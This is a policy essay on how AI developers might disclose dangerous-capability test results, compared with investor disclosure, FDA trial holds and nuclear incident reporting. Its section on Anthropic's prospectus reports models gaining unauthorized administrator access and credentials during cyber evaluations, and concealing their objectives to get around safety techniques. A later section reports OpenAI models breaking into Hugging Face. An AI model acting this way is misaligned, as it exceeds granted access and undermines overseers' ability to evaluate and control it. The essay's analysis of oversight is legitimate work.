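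This calculation slightly understates the case for investor disclosure, because the danger recurs every year and a share price reflects many years of future profits. Suppose investors value the company at about 33 times the cash it will pay out next year, because they want a return 3 percentage points above its growth rate. They would want another 0.1 percentage points to make up for the yearly risk of losing everything, which would lower the multiple to about 32 and the company's value by about 3 percent, or nearly $50 billion. Many investors would want to know that, and a court could well find the risk material.

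Investors who know about a risk may still accept it. A safeguard that cost $5 billion a year and removed the danger completely would save the public $10 billion a year, but it would save the shareholders paying for it only $1.5 billion. A fully informed shareholder who cared only about this company's profits would vote against it. Large index funds might vote for it, because a $10 trillion disaster would damage the other companies they own. Securities law does little to help them, because materiality normally concerns the value of the shares being sold, not the rest of the investor's portfolio.

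The calculation doesn't settle whether a risk of human extinction is material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even a 10 percent chance of losing all of a $1.5 trillion company has an expected cost of $150 billion, which would be material. But an investor who avoided AI shares and bought government bonds would lose everything as well. A danger that would destroy all investments equally gives no financial reason to prefer one to another, so on this reasoning it isn't material. No court appears to have had to choose between these answers. No one would be left to sue after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit could not deter a company from hiding the risk.

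Strauss and colleagues point out that people who worry about AI catastrophe, like investors, multiply the probability of a harm by its magnitude. But people who worry about catastrophe count the harm to everyone, not only to investors.

### An AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues model their proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company that suffers a material attack must describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effect within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It may leave out technical details if disclosing them would interfere with its response. A companion rule requires the annual report to explain how the company manages cyber risks and who oversees them.

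The rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the attorney general tells the SEC in writing that immediate publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay by another 30 days, and by a further 60 in extraordinary cases involving national security. After those 120 days, only the SEC can grant more time. AT&T received two such delays in 2024, after hackers copied call records covering nearly all of its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and told the public in July. A similar exception could be useful for AI if a test showed that a model could exploit an unpatched flaw in widely used software.

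Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule has worked, because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable form. They also credit the long preparation, since companies had twelve years to get used to the subject between the SEC's 2011 guidance on cybersecurity and the rule.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, to see what companies already disclose. Most were about business deals and financial results, and very few discussed safety. Of the filings a language model could read, it classed about two-thirds (4,952) as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Many companies used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for news that fits nowhere else, which Strauss and colleagues take as a sign of confusion. Amazon made 14 filings, the most of the large technology companies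 they counted.

These numbers show that companies mostly use the form to promote their AI business. They are weaker evidence that companies are hiding dangers, because companies with no bad news would file the same kind of reports, and Strauss and colleagues don't compare these filings with filings on other subjects. The data also end before SpaceX or Anthropic sold shares to the public. Annual reports are a little better at disclosing risk. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in 2024, though they say much of the wording was generic.

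The part of the proposal that matters most for dangerous-capability results is what would trigger a report. Strauss and colleagues define an AI incident by its effect on the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that forces a company to compensate its customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model. They prefer this definition to capability thresholds, which they call arbitrary. They would have companies watch some safety measurements, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards, but only as a prompt to ask whether something material has happened.

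Under their rule, the eight successes in 20 would not by themselves require a report. If they caused an expensive delay, the developer would have to announce the lost revenue, but it might explain the cause only with a phrase like "additional safety testing". If the developer added its filters quickly and released the model on time, investors might hear nothing. Even this stronger version of investor disclosure would therefore mostly reveal accidents and expensive delays.

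The proposal also depends on companies being listed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed when Strauss and colleagues wrote, which they blamed on the 2012 JOBS Act. The law raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting publicly from 500 to 2,000, and excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can also count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles, and would make a company report publicly once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Anthropic has since listed by choice, but OpenAI would still be exempt from the new AI item unless Congress or the SEC changed these limits.

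### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, is the best test so far of what existing law can produce. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. That section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But length is a poor measure of candor. The second-longest section in the chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not generally thought to pose a catastrophic risk.

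Parts of the filing are direct. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A careful lawyer would write this way after the Facebook ruling, stating the past event next to the future risk.

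Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. An investor could learn much more from this account than from a general warning about cyber risk.

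Some of the most important admissions are about Anthropic's ability to evaluate its models. Nolan reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also uses its models to write much of its code and, increasingly, to do its safety research. AI might therefore advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to the filing, as quoted by Ortutay. If that happened, any disclosure based on test results would become less reliable, including the system cards that SB 53 relies on.

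The passages journalists quoted about dangerous abilities are all in words, with no success rates, numbers of attempts or margins above a threshold. An investor could not use them to tell whether the latest model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the one before. Investors have to look for such numbers in the system cards, which securities law does not require.

The filing is more guarded about extinction. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In that sentence Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concern. Amodei has given his own estimate, and in September one of the company's researchers publicly put the odds of extinction above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).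 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI risk, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Both judgments are reasonable, since Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say they believe.

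SpaceX devoted far less space to risk, although it has a rocket business as well as an AI one. The risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) take up 38 pages, from page 26 to page 64 according to the contents page. In the part on AI regulation and content, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns mainly about legal and reputational trouble from deepfakes, explicit images and Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. It describes current investigations, including one by Ireland's privacy regulator. The same part lists California's and New York's frontier AI laws as possible sources of cost and delay.

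Both companies were following the same rules, so the difference between them probably owes a lot to their cultures. Anthropic had talked about catastrophic risk for years and would have looked evasive if it had stopped in its prospectus. Shareholders may not demand the missing material either. When the SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about omissions in SpaceX's filing, it pointed to the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Investors have good reason to ask about those departures, but the answer would reveal little about whether Grok could help someone build a weapon.

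Strauss and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline companies by making it cheaper for well-run firms to raise money and more expensive for careless ones. There was little sign of this on Anthropic's first day of trading, when the shares jumped despite the warnings. Investors may have weighed the risks and still thought the shares were cheap, or they may not have read the 93 pages. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so a fall in its share price would not quickly stop its work. But it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing and may need investors again soon.

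Shareholders who disliked what they read could do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. This arrangement might protect safety from impatient investors, but it also prevents worried investors from forcing the company to be more careful.

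Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, thinks investors are the wrong audience for much of this information. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti points out that Anthropic described harms to the public only as possible costs to itself. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering how the company's products could harm everyone else, including who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Some of the omissions Chakravorti lists are not very convincing, including a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and the treatment of Kenyan workers who labeled toxic content, because neither case involved an Anthropic product.

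The proposal has some basis in existing law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort rather than results. Delaware law requires the company to send the report only to shareholders, and only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance these aims.

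## The case for announcing each bad finding, as drug developers do

Writers can easily hide one bad result in a report that covers a whole year or a whole company. When the FDA stops an important trial, the drug developer usually announces it within days, in a page or two that names the drug, the trial and the problem. An AI developer that copied this would publish a notice each time a model failed a safety test by crossing a capability threshold, rather than waiting for the next system card or quarterly report.

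Such a notice is useful largely because it is dated. Suppose the developer in the payroll example announces on October 6 that its model succeeded eight times against a threshold of five, and then releases the model on October 9. Anyone could ask what safeguards it built in those three days. A system card published on October 9 might contain the same result, but readers could not tell whether the company had known for three days or six months. If the developer shelved the model, it would publish no system card, but the announcement would already be public.

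Announcing a bad finding also doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a disaster is. When the FDA halts a trial over a liver problem, the drug company doesn't have to work out how many future patients the problem might kill before it tells investors about the halt. The halt has already happened, and investors can see that it delays the drug.

### From registration to results

Since 2007, federal law has required companies to register most drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government database, within 21 days after enrolling the first patient. Small first-stage trials are exempt. Each entry describes the trial's design, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. The site keeps old versions of each entry, so outsiders can see whether a company changed the primary outcome later. Leading medical journals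 are stricter and generally refuse to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling anyone.

Some evidence suggests that registration makes reported results more honest. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one American research institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration was rare, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment also improved over those years, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

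Once a trial is running, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current text of the federal rule, gives the company 15 days to tell the FDA about any reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. The company must also send the report to every doctor who is testing the drug. A reaction counts as unexpected if it is worse than those described in the company's safety brochure. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. A single case can require a report when the injury is rare and drugs are known to cause it. The company must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people.

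For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the limit is seven days from when the company first receives the information. The 15-day limit starts only when the company decides that a finding qualifies, so the company can take a long time to decide. New York's AI law may allow the same delay. Under the drug rule, a report need not be an admission that the drug caused the harm. A company can therefore report before it is sure what happened, without conceding anything in court.

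The public doesn't see these reports when the company files them. The FDA reads them and may respond with a clinical hold, which stops a trial from starting or continuing. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, unqualified doctors and a misleading safety brochure. The FDA can also impose a hold because it lacks the information to judge the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. It can stop a later-stage trial if the design clearly can't meet the trial's objectives.

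Unless patients are in immediate danger, FDA staff first try to settle the problem with the company. If that fails, they can order the hold by telephone, but they must explain it in writing within 30 days. During the hold, the company may not enroll new patients and normally has to take current ones off the drug. Once the company has answered every point in the written explanation, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the answers are good enough, and the trial can't resume until the FDA tells the company it can.

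The FDA notes in its guidance that discussion resolves most potential clinical holds before the agency issues an order. Outsiders therefore hear mainly about the disagreements that discussion didn't settle.

The last step is to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the final data on the primary outcome. Companies can delay for up to two more years if the FDA has not yet approved the drug. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials with results due and reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent and not at all for 36 percent. The FDA could have fined the sponsors who missed the deadline over $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Without enforcement, AI developers would probably comply no better with a registry of AI tests, though the registry would still show which results were missing.

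### Why the news comes from the company

The FDA normally can't announce a hold itself. Before testing a new drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, the FDA may not disclose that an IND exists unless that fact is already public. The aim is to stop competitors from learning what a company is working on. Even after the company acknowledges the IND, the FDA generally keeps the contents confidential until it approves the drug.

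Companies give up much of this secrecy voluntarily. Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, reports that companies or third parties already disclose about 96 percent of applications for novel drugs. The FDA now encourages companies to disclose each one when they file it. FDA researchers also found that companies had announced 222 of 249 applications to sell a drug, typically within a week, according to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. But companies have good reason to announce an application, because it is a sign of progress. These announcements don't prove that companies would also announce a hold, which is bad news.

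The FDA does sometimes disclose bad findings itself. In November 2026, just after rejecting Capricor's cell therapy for the second time, it publicly accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) called the statement unusual. The FDA also began publishing its rejection letters in 2025, but it appears to have paused, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

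No item on Form 8-K mentions clinical holds, so a company has to decide whether a hold is material. That depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a hold cuts a drug's chance of approval from 50 percent to 30 percent and so reduces its value by 40 percent. If the drug accounts for 60 percent of a small company's value, the shares should fall by 24 percent, and the hold is clearly material. If the drug accounts for 1 percent of a large company's value, the loss is 0.4 percent, and the company may not disclose the hold.

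Small companies have other reasons to announce a hold. If a company has told investors that it will finish enrolling patients by December, a hold may make that statement misleading. Doctors at dozens of hospitals know that enrollment has stopped, so the news may leak. A company with no products on the market also needs to sell new shares often, and it can't safely do so while hiding a material setback.

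By the same calculation, if Alphabet and a smaller developer that depends on one family of models both delayed a model for the same safety reason, investors might hear about it only from the smaller developer.

### Biohaven's partial hold

A trial hold in September 2026 shows what the convention can produce. Only weeks after Biohaven sold the rights to its epilepsy drug opakalim in a licensing deal, the FDA told it to stop recruiting for RISE-2, a late-stage trial of the drug, until it supplied more data about a metabolite, a substance related to the drug, found in rodent studies. Patients already in the trial could keep taking opakalim.

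Biohaven disclosed this in a regulatory filing, and its shares fell by more than 10 percent on September 10 (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug*). Investors learned which trial had stopped, why, and what would have to happen before it could restart. They also learned that a second late-stage trial, RISE-3, was unaffected and still due to report results that year.

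The finding came from animals, so like a dangerous-capability result, it was evidence that something could go wrong outside the laboratory. But the fall in the share price doesn't measure the danger to patients. Some analysts thought Biohaven needed RISE-2 to win approval, so investors may have been worried mostly about the delay.

Investors can react much more strongly when a patient dies. The FDA halted Rocket Pharmaceuticals' trial of a gene therapy for an inherited heart disease on Friday, May 23, 2025, after a patient suffered a severe reaction and later died. Rocket announced the hold on Tuesday, after a holiday weekend, and its shares lost more than 60 percent that day. The FDA lifted the hold in August.

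### When silence is lawful

A hold is hard to keep quiet, but the FDA often voices concerns without imposing one. The leading case on disclosing such concerns is *Tongue v. Sanofi*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2016. Sanofi wanted approval for Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis. FDA staff had repeatedly warned Sanofi that its trials worried them because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was getting. Sanofi told investors it was optimistic and did not mention these warnings. When the FDA published its concerns in November 2013, a security whose payout depended partly on Lemtrada's approval lost more than 60 percent of its value.

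The court ruled for Sanofi. It reasoned that sophisticated investors know the FDA and drug companies argue throughout development, and that a company giving an honest opinion need not list every fact against it. The FDA had also not ruled out accepting the trials if the drug's effect was very large, so Sanofi's optimism did not contradict what the FDA had told it. The FDA rejected Lemtrada that December and approved it less than a year later.

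By the same reasoning, a developer with eight successes in 20 could probably say it was "confident" its next model would be ready by spring, as long as it believed that.

Two 2025 rulings from the federal trial court in Manhattan, both described in Goodwin's *Securities Litigation Against Life Sciences 2025 YIR*, show when a drug company must tell investors about a bad finding. Checkpoint Therapeutics had not told investors that FDA inspectors had found problems at a contractor's factory and recommended against approving its skin-cancer drug. The judge dismissed the suit in May, ruling that Checkpoint had no "freestanding legal duty" to disclose the findings until it became clear that they would get in the way of approval.

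In September, another judge let part of a suit against BrainStorm Cell Therapeutics continue because of what the company had said, whereas Checkpoint had been allowed to say nothing about a bad finding. BrainStorm was testing a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and its description of the FDA's views on the trial's design plausibly contradicted feedback the company had just received. It had also made statements about the treatment's safety although, according to the plaintiffs, more patients had died in the treated group than in the placebo group.

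A company can leave a bad finding undisclosed for months. In *Hills v. BioXcel Therapeutics, Inc.* (Nagala, 2025), a federal judge in Connecticut considered a suit over a trial of a drug for agitation in Alzheimer's patients. According to the complaint, FDA inspectors gave the doctor in charge of one trial site a list of problems on December 21, 2022. The problems included inadequate records for 25 of the 37 patients whose files the inspectors reviewed, and the site had enrolled 40 percent of the trial's patients. BioXcel first disclosed the list in an 8-K filing on June 29, 2023, more than six months later. The judge allowed claims over some of the company's statements to proceed.

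Even a company that responds well to a danger can mislead investors about it. Odonate Therapeutics allegedly learned in 2018 that unexpectedly many patients in its breast-cancer trial had low white blood cell counts, and launched an urgent program to help hospitals cope. It didn't tell investors about the program and kept making positive statements about the drug. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of California Denies Motion To Dismiss Securities Fraud Claims* (2021), the judge let the suit continue, finding it plausible that the company was both protecting its patients and misleading its shareholders. An AI developer that quietly added filters while praising its model's safety could face a similar claim.

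Most such suits fail early. Greene, York-Erwin and colleagues studied suits over statements about trials or FDA approval against companies that had not yet brought a product to market. Courts completely dismissed the suits in 68.6 percent of 70 decisions between 2005 and 2017, and in 68.2 percent of 44 decisions between July 2017 and March 2022. Within the first period, the rate rose from 56 percent through 2011 to 76 percent from 2012 to 2017. The group consists of defense lawyers and an insurance broker, who have an interest in showing that biotech companies are safe to insure. But Goodwin, another law firm that defends companies, reviewed 2025 dismissal rulings for a wider range of health companies and found that about two-thirds favored defendants.

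These figures don't show that two-thirds of the companies were candid. Courts dismiss many suits because investors can't show that executives knew their statements were misleading. Investors also rarely sue until bad news has come out and the share price has fallen, so the figures leave out findings that stay hidden. Still, a one-in-three chance of years of litigation gives a careful company a reason to disclose.

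Regulators may now find it easier to catch misleading statements. On August 31, 2026, the SEC (2026) announced an information-sharing agreement with the FDA. Under the three-year agreement, the SEC may use the FDA's nonpublic records to review company filings and investigate possible fraud, according to Goodwin's *FDA and SEC Announce MOU to Increase Collaboration Between the Agencies* (2026). A company may tell investors that it "reached alignment" with the FDA, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA and SEC Compare Notes* puts it, while the FDA's minutes of the same meeting list unresolved problems. An internal FDA analysis from 2015, cited in the agency's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), suggests that such gaps are common when the FDA rejects a drug. For most AI evaluations, no government agency has its own account of what happened, so the SEC would have much less to compare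 with a developer's statements.

### Registering an AI evaluation

An AI version of the drug model could follow the same sequence.

| Step | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Company registers the design and primary outcome | Developer registers the task, number of attempts and threshold |
| During the test | Company reports serious reactions to the FDA in 7 or 15 days | Developer reports dangerous surprises to a government office |
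| After a bad result | FDA may impose a hold | Developer applies its own policy, since no US agency has a similar power |
| Public notice | Company announces the hold | Developer announces that the model crossed the threshold |
| Later | Company posts full results | Developer posts results, including those below the threshold |

The developer in the payroll example would register its test before starting, specifying one replica network, 20 attempts, no human help and a threshold of five successes. It might use a code name for the model to avoid revealing its plans. Within, say, four business days of confirming the result, it would announce that the model had succeeded eight times, that the previous model never had, and that it was delaying the release. A listed company could use Form 8-K, but an unlisted one such as OpenAI would need a separate rule.

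Registration would make it harder to publish only the most flattering result. Suppose a model's true success rate on the payroll test is 40 percent. It has about a 5 percent chance of falling below the threshold of five successes in 20 attempts. If the developer runs the test five times with slightly different instructions, the chance that at least one run falls below the threshold rises to about 23 percent. The developer could then publish only that run, and every number in its report would be accurate. If it had registered all five runs, readers would know that four were missing.

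It would also stop a developer from raising the threshold from five to ten after seeing the result, but not from choosing ten at the start. Drug companies have less freedom in what they choose because the FDA comments on the primary outcome of important trials and can refuse to approve a drug if it thinks the company measured the wrong thing.

A developer could also try the test privately and register it only if the model seemed likely to stay below the threshold. This is a serious weakness because an AI developer may need only a few employees and some computers to run a test in secret. A drug company can't easily do the same, since a trial requires the FDA's permission, an ethics board, hospitals and patients. A registry would work better if developers had to register each new model before testing began and list every test that informed the decision to release it.

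Registering its test methods can also help a company defend itself in court. Apellis Pharmaceuticals reported no cases of a dangerous eye inflammation in its trials of a drug for vision loss, but cases appeared after the drug went on sale. Investors sued, alleging that the company had concealed how rarely it checked for the condition. A federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the suit in March 2025, partly because the testing schedule was on ClinicalTrials.gov, though the investors have appealed. An AI developer that registered its methods could use the same defense if its tests later proved too weak. That would encourage companies to register, but few ordinary investors would understand from a technical entry that a test was likely to miss something.

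Investors might also react differently to a bad finding about an AI model. A toxic metabolite makes a drug less valuable, whereas a model that can break into a company's network is probably also good at finding security flaws and writing software, so its developer's shares might rise on the news. The announcement would still inform regulators and the developer's customers, but investors might not see the result as bad, and the developer would not reliably lose money over it.

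### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Most people who have looked to the FDA as a model for AI have been more interested in its power to approve products than in how companies announce bad news. In *Safe before sale* (2023), for example, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew on the FDA to argue that developers should have to show regulators that their most capable models are safe before selling them.

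Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. Their paper *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines what they call approval regulation, in which a company must carry out required experiments and then get a government license. They think it would fit frontier AI badly if lawmakers copied it too simply. Developers and customers keep modifying a model after its release, whereas a drug is a fixed chemical that regulators can define. Regulators can also name the main ways a drug might hurt a patient, but nobody has a complete list of the harms AI could cause. Responsibility for an AI system is spread among the developer, the companies that supply its computers and those that build products on its models.

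Some of these objections apply less to announcements than to licenses. A developer can report that a particular version of a model crossed a threshold without anyone deciding whether the whole product is safe. Later modifications would make the result out of date but not false. Carpenter and Ezell also think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable. A public registry could supply some of that experience.

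Their point about harms that spread is harder to answer. A bad reaction in a drug trial normally injures the person taking the drug, who has agreed to the risk, and pausing the trial can protect the next patient. An AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a notice issued after the final score would have come after the damage. A registry entry made before the test could have recorded that OpenAI was about to test an unreleased model's hacking ability, but Hugging Face would have had no particular reason to think it was in danger.

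## The case for fixed reporting triggers and an expert regulator, as in nuclear power

If the protection system shuts down a running reactor in the United States, the operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours, even if the cause was a faulty sensor and nobody was in danger. The operator doesn't get to decide whether the shutdown was important enough to report. A similar approach to AI would list the events that must be reported, with a deadline for each, and engineers at a government office would then work out what the reports mean.

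The best argument for such a list is that a company is badly placed to judge which of its own mishaps matter. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was at 9 percent power, was undamaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned in a memo that crews at other plants could make the same mistake, but the warning never reached them. On March 28, 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor by the same designer was running at almost full power. The crew cut back the emergency pumps and didn't stop the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

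The 1977 event was trivial by any test of materiality, since the owners only had to make some repairs and lost some output. It mattered because of what it revealed about other companies' reactors, which the owners had little reason to study.

Fixed triggers also leave less room to argue about what must be reported. An executive who would rather stay silent can usually find a reason to call something immaterial, but plant records show whether a reactor shut down, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every site. Filing a report is also not very embarrassing, because every operator files them.

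### One hour, four hours, eight hours, 60 days

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for the first telephone call, and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* covers the later written account, the licensee event report. The table gives the main triggers.

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers a report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from its license conditions in order to protect the public |
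| 4 hours | The protection system shuts down a running reactor; the license requires a shutdown; the operator plans a news release about a safety matter or notifies another agency of one |
| 8 hours | Emergency generators or pumps start because the plant needs them; a safety barrier is seriously degraded; an ambulance takes a contaminated worker to hospital |
| 60 days | A written report on most of these events, and on others such as a single fault that disables two independent safety systems |

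In a declared emergency, the operator calls state or local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards. During any reported event, the operator must keep passing on what it learns, including "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An AI developer under the same duty would have to report what its model had done even if it could not yet explain it.

The written report must give the cause of each failure if known, how the operator discovered it, the make and model number of each failed part, and any similar events at the plant that the operator knows of. It must also identify the backup systems that could have done the failed system's job. An expert who has never visited the plant should be able to understand everything that happened, and the operator must name an employee who can answer questions. The duty to report does not depend on how important the part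 that started the event was. An operator that discovers an old problem must still report it if it occurred within the previous three years.

Some triggers on the list, such as a reactor shutdown, are matters of fact, but operators must still judge whether a barrier is "seriously degraded". The rules also leave out a good deal. For example, an operator need not report a broken pump as a loss of a safety function if a second pump in the same system was working.

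Nuclear operators don't have to report that a safety system started as part of a planned test, an exception that would matter a great deal for AI. A developer could point out that a dangerous-capability evaluation is also a planned test, and SB 53, California's AI safety law, has a similar exception for deception that testers set out to provoke. But operators do have to report flaws that a test reveals, such as a pump that would not have worked in an accident. An AI rule would likewise have to make the finding reportable, however the developer came by it. In the payroll example, the developer would have to report that eight of the 20 planned attempts succeeded, since it had not planned that result.

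Under Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, suppliers must report serious safety flaws themselves. A company that sells safety equipment to nuclear plants has 60 days to evaluate a flaw that might create a substantial safety hazard, or to send an interim report explaining why it needs longer. Once a director or responsible officer learns that the flaw qualifies, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. If a supplier can't judge how a flaw would affect its customers' plants, it must tell the customers so that they can evaluate it. Many businesses now rely on a few companies' AI models, so a similar rule for AI could require a developer to warn every business customer when it finds that a safeguard doesn't work.

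The public can see most of these reports quickly. The NRC normally posts telephone notifications on its website by the next working day and adds the written reports to a searchable public library soon after they arrive. It withholds security details. By contrast, the AI incident reports that California's emergency office receives are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Pressure to shorten the list

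A fixed list of triggers can become outdated or include trivial events. The NRC rewrote its list in 1983 because operators sometimes found the old criteria vague and the agency was getting calls of little value, according to NRC's *Immediate Notification Requirement For Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, petitioned the agency to abolish immediate notification for everything short of an emergency. NRC staff responded in 2024 with a narrower plan to drop only triggers that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action, or duplicate something the agency can track another way.

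The NRC gives two purposes for immediate reports. They let it act at once when it needs to, and they give it accurate information when the public is worried. The industry has a point about the first purpose, since a call at 2 a.m. achieves little more than the written report would if nobody at the NRC needs to act before morning. But a neighbor who hears sirens at a plant still wants to know that evening what happened.

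The agency has since made the question part of a much larger rewrite of its rules, which President Trump ordered in 2025. The package published in September would update the rules on nonemergency events, clarify those on defects and cut routine reporting (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). In February the agency expected to publish the final rule on November 23 (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but by September the date had moved back to March 31, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

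The rewrite may also affect how independently the agency can judge what it receives. The same timeline includes a rule rescinding functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews the agency's safety work. A letter to the NRC's chairman, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, cites 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. The letter questions whether the agency has weighed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

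Still, the NRC's rules for advanced reactors, which became final in March 2026, keep the basic structure of one-, four- and eight-hour reports but give operators another way to file some of them, according to the eCFR.

### From small events to large ones

The reports are useful mainly because the NRC analyzes them. Since 1979, its accident precursor program has used them to estimate how close each event came to a meltdown.

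Analysts first screen the reports, a few hundred a year, for events in which a plant lost something it would need to keep its core cool. For each serious candidate, they adjust a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of how the plant's parts can fail together, to match what happened. The adjusted model treats whatever failed in the event as failed, but gives whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing, because it may have worked by luck. The model then gives the chance that such an event would have damaged the core, called the conditional core damage probability.

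Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and both of its emergency generators start. The conditional probability treats the loss of the grid as certain but still includes the chance that the generators could have failed. If both would fail together in one such storm out of 500, and the crew would then fail to restore cooling in time in one case out of five, the conditional probability is 1 in 2,500.

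The NRC calls an event a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. If a safety system was out of order for weeks but no accident began, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period, and apply the same cut-offs. The last significant precursor the NRC identified in the two decades after 2000 was again at Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten deep into the reactor's lid by 2002.

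The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa came close to the upper cut-off on August 10, 2020, when a windstorm with gusts of around 100 miles an hour knocked out its connections to the grid. The reactor shut down automatically and both emergency generators started. River debris then clogged a strainer in one of the two systems that supply the generators with cooling water, and workers had to bypass the strainer. Grid power returned the next day, and the core was not damaged.

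The operator, NextEra, declared the lowest class of emergency, which by itself required a call to the NRC within an hour. It had until October 9 to submit a written report. The NRC's analysts used the risk model to study what would have happened if the generators had failed too, and in early 2021 they estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000. This was just below the threshold for a significant precursor and among the highest results in many years.

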